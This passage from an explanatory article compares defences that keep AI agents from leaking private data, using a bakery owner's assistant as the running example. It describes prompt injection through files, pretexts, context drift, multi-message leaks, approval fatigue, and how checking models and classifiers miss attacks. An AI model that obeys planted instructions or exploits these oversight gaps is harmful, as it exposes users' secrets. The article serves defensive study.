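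The last two rows show that without the checking model, the system either completes nothing or leaks about a quarter of the items. The zero completion rate is somewhat artificial, because the simulated owners ignored every request for permission, so a blocked message could never go out. But FlowSeal does depend on the checking model, since the proof that it protects confidentiality assumes that this model makes no mistakes.

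The threat model excludes prompt injection. Code would intercept every message, including any caused by an injection, but nobody has measured how well the checking model would handle those. Shim and colleagues also write that FIDES relies on its language model for enforcement and is therefore vulnerable to their disguised requests, but Costa and colleagues describe ordinary code that checks every tool call against the labels. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, so their experiments don't show how it would handle a disguised request.

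### Measures that vendors offer

Meta illustrates its Rule of Two with several hypothetical agents. A travel assistant may read the web and the user's private data, but a person confirms each booking, and the assistant opens only addresses that come from trusted sources. A research assistant may browse freely in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent with access to internal systems reads only material whose authors the company trusts. Meta reports no test of how many leaks the rule prevents.

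OpenAI offers a restriction of this type as a setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts from June. Lockdown Mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and restricts images in replies. These are channels that attackers used in the disclosed leaks. The "Elevated Risk" labels only warn users about certain features.

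OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that is meant to stop the last stage of a leak but isn't guaranteed to. Planted instructions can still enter the context and distort an answer. Data may still escape through connected apps, which the setting doesn't automatically disable in workspaces that a company manages. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and users can turn it off for a single chat.

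Lockdown Mode would suit the bakery's owner when she goes through her accounts with ChatGPT, but not the assistant that answers bidders, because the mode removes most of the functions such an assistant relies on. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode.

### Asking a person

The owner could read every letter before it goes out. In principle this can catch any kind of leak, because she knows what she has approved and what the bidders may learn. But people who have to approve many actions soon stop looking closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

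Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The developer blog Hyrax reports that in a test with dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. A classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as the session went on.

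Anthropic uses these results to justify letting the classifier replace most approvals. This seems reasonable for routine commands, but the classifier is itself a model, and it may stop less than the 89% it stopped in a fixed test set once attackers adapt to it. The testers were reviewing computer commands, and an owner reading a letter to a bidder about her own bakery would probably notice more than they did, at least in the first few letters.

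*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

A person can also approve each step correctly and still miss what the steps do together. For example, the owner might approve the two remarks about turnover weeks apart, without noticing that together they reveal her minimum price. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with a monitor that reminds the user of the original intention and shows what the next action would complete. The monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects that agents caused.

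Asking users fewer, larger questions may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single requests. The figures suggest that users read plans more carefully, though they are not directly comparable because people may reject a plan when they prefer another approach.

### Whether isolation blocks too many legitimate requests

The 34-point loss with FIDES supports the common objection that isolating a model makes it safe by making it useless. Kim and colleagues likewise describe a general trade-off in which more flexible agents give attackers more openings. But how much an operator loses depends heavily on the job. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must see the data before it can choose its next step. It must for 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 43.8% of the bank tasks and 42.9%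 of the Slack tasks.

Many of the bank tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. The rules block the payment because a planted instruction in the file would look the same as a genuine one. This refusal is deliberate, and a better model would not remove it. The same applies to refusing the genuine valuer in the impossibility argument, because no rule can distinguish the valuer's request from an impostor's without further evidence.

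FlowSeal's loss appears instead in legitimate requests for protected information. Its 72.4% comes from harmless tasks that never required such information, so it is weak evidence of how FlowSeal handles these requests. A separate test used legitimate requests for which the owner would give permission if asked. FlowSeal delivered the information in 32.7% of these cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the four other defences in the test, partly because the assistant asked for permission less often. If the bakery's accountant needed the lowest price for a tax estimate, he would often have to telephone the owner.

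Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to flow control because it counts every blocked action as a failure but lets the unprotected agent act without restriction. In real products, an unprotected agent would have to ask for permission before most consequential actions. The researchers therefore count how often a person has to step in, assuming that an agent with flow control asks only when an action breaks the rules. On AgentDojo, basic flow control cut these interruptions by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

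The paper's own agent, Prudentia, knows the labels and rules and plans around them. It cut interruptions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks when nobody was available to answer. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole text. If a harmless email contains ten jobs, the user vouches for it once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks a planted instruction in the email, the rules will treat that instruction as trusted too. Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for declassification, because whether a disclosure is proper depends too much on the situation.

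The objection is therefore right about assistants that must act alone on strangers' mail. Where a person can answer the assistant's questions, much of the loss is reduced to a delay, and flow control can keep the questions few enough for the person to read. Kolluri and colleagues' figures don't show whether the questions are few enough, because the researchers assumed that nobody attacks and that the person approves every legitimate action.

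### Which defences also cover framing and drift

Most of these defences target prompt injection. Whether they also help against a plausible pretext or a long, friendly exchange depends on what information they use to make decisions.

AirGapAgent protects against both misleading framing and context drift if the minimiser has kept the secret out of the model's context, because the model can't reveal information it doesn't have. A pretext could still work through the question that the software passes to the user. A list of permitted destinations also works regardless of framing or conversation length, but it doesn't protect against people on the list.

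The planner in a split design never reads the bidder's text, so a pretext in his mail can't persuade it. It can still mishandle a secret it holds. If the owner talks to the planner all afternoon about the sale, its behaviour may drift like any other model's. Rahman and Kim's agent took only one step, so their experiment couldn't show such drift.

Reader lists cover all three routes, since the code checks only where the data came from and who would receive it. Restrictive labels accumulate in the context over a long session, so the defence becomes stricter and blocks more letters by mistake. Some systems, however, make an exception to the reader lists. Kolluri and colleagues allow a message to go out if its recipients may read the data or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. This lets users share their own secrets on purpose, but it would also let through a letter that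 the assistant sent to the wrong person by mistake after a long session with the owner alone. An owner who worries about such mistakes should apply the reader lists without that exception.

FIDES also treats whatever the user types as trusted. On the bakery's website, the person typing is a bidder, so the operator would have to label the chat window as untrusted.

Of these systems, only FlowSeal was tested mainly on disguised requests. Its checking model doesn't see the conversation, so a long exchange can't gradually influence it. But Shim and colleagues acknowledge that a secret might leak across several messages that each look harmless alone.

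Human approval protects against misleading framing only if the person approving knows more than the model does. The owner knows whether she hired a valuer, but an employee who approves letters for her may believe the same false claim as the assistant. Anthropic's testers missed more and more as their sessions went on, so approval is weakest against context drift late in a session, when it is most needed.
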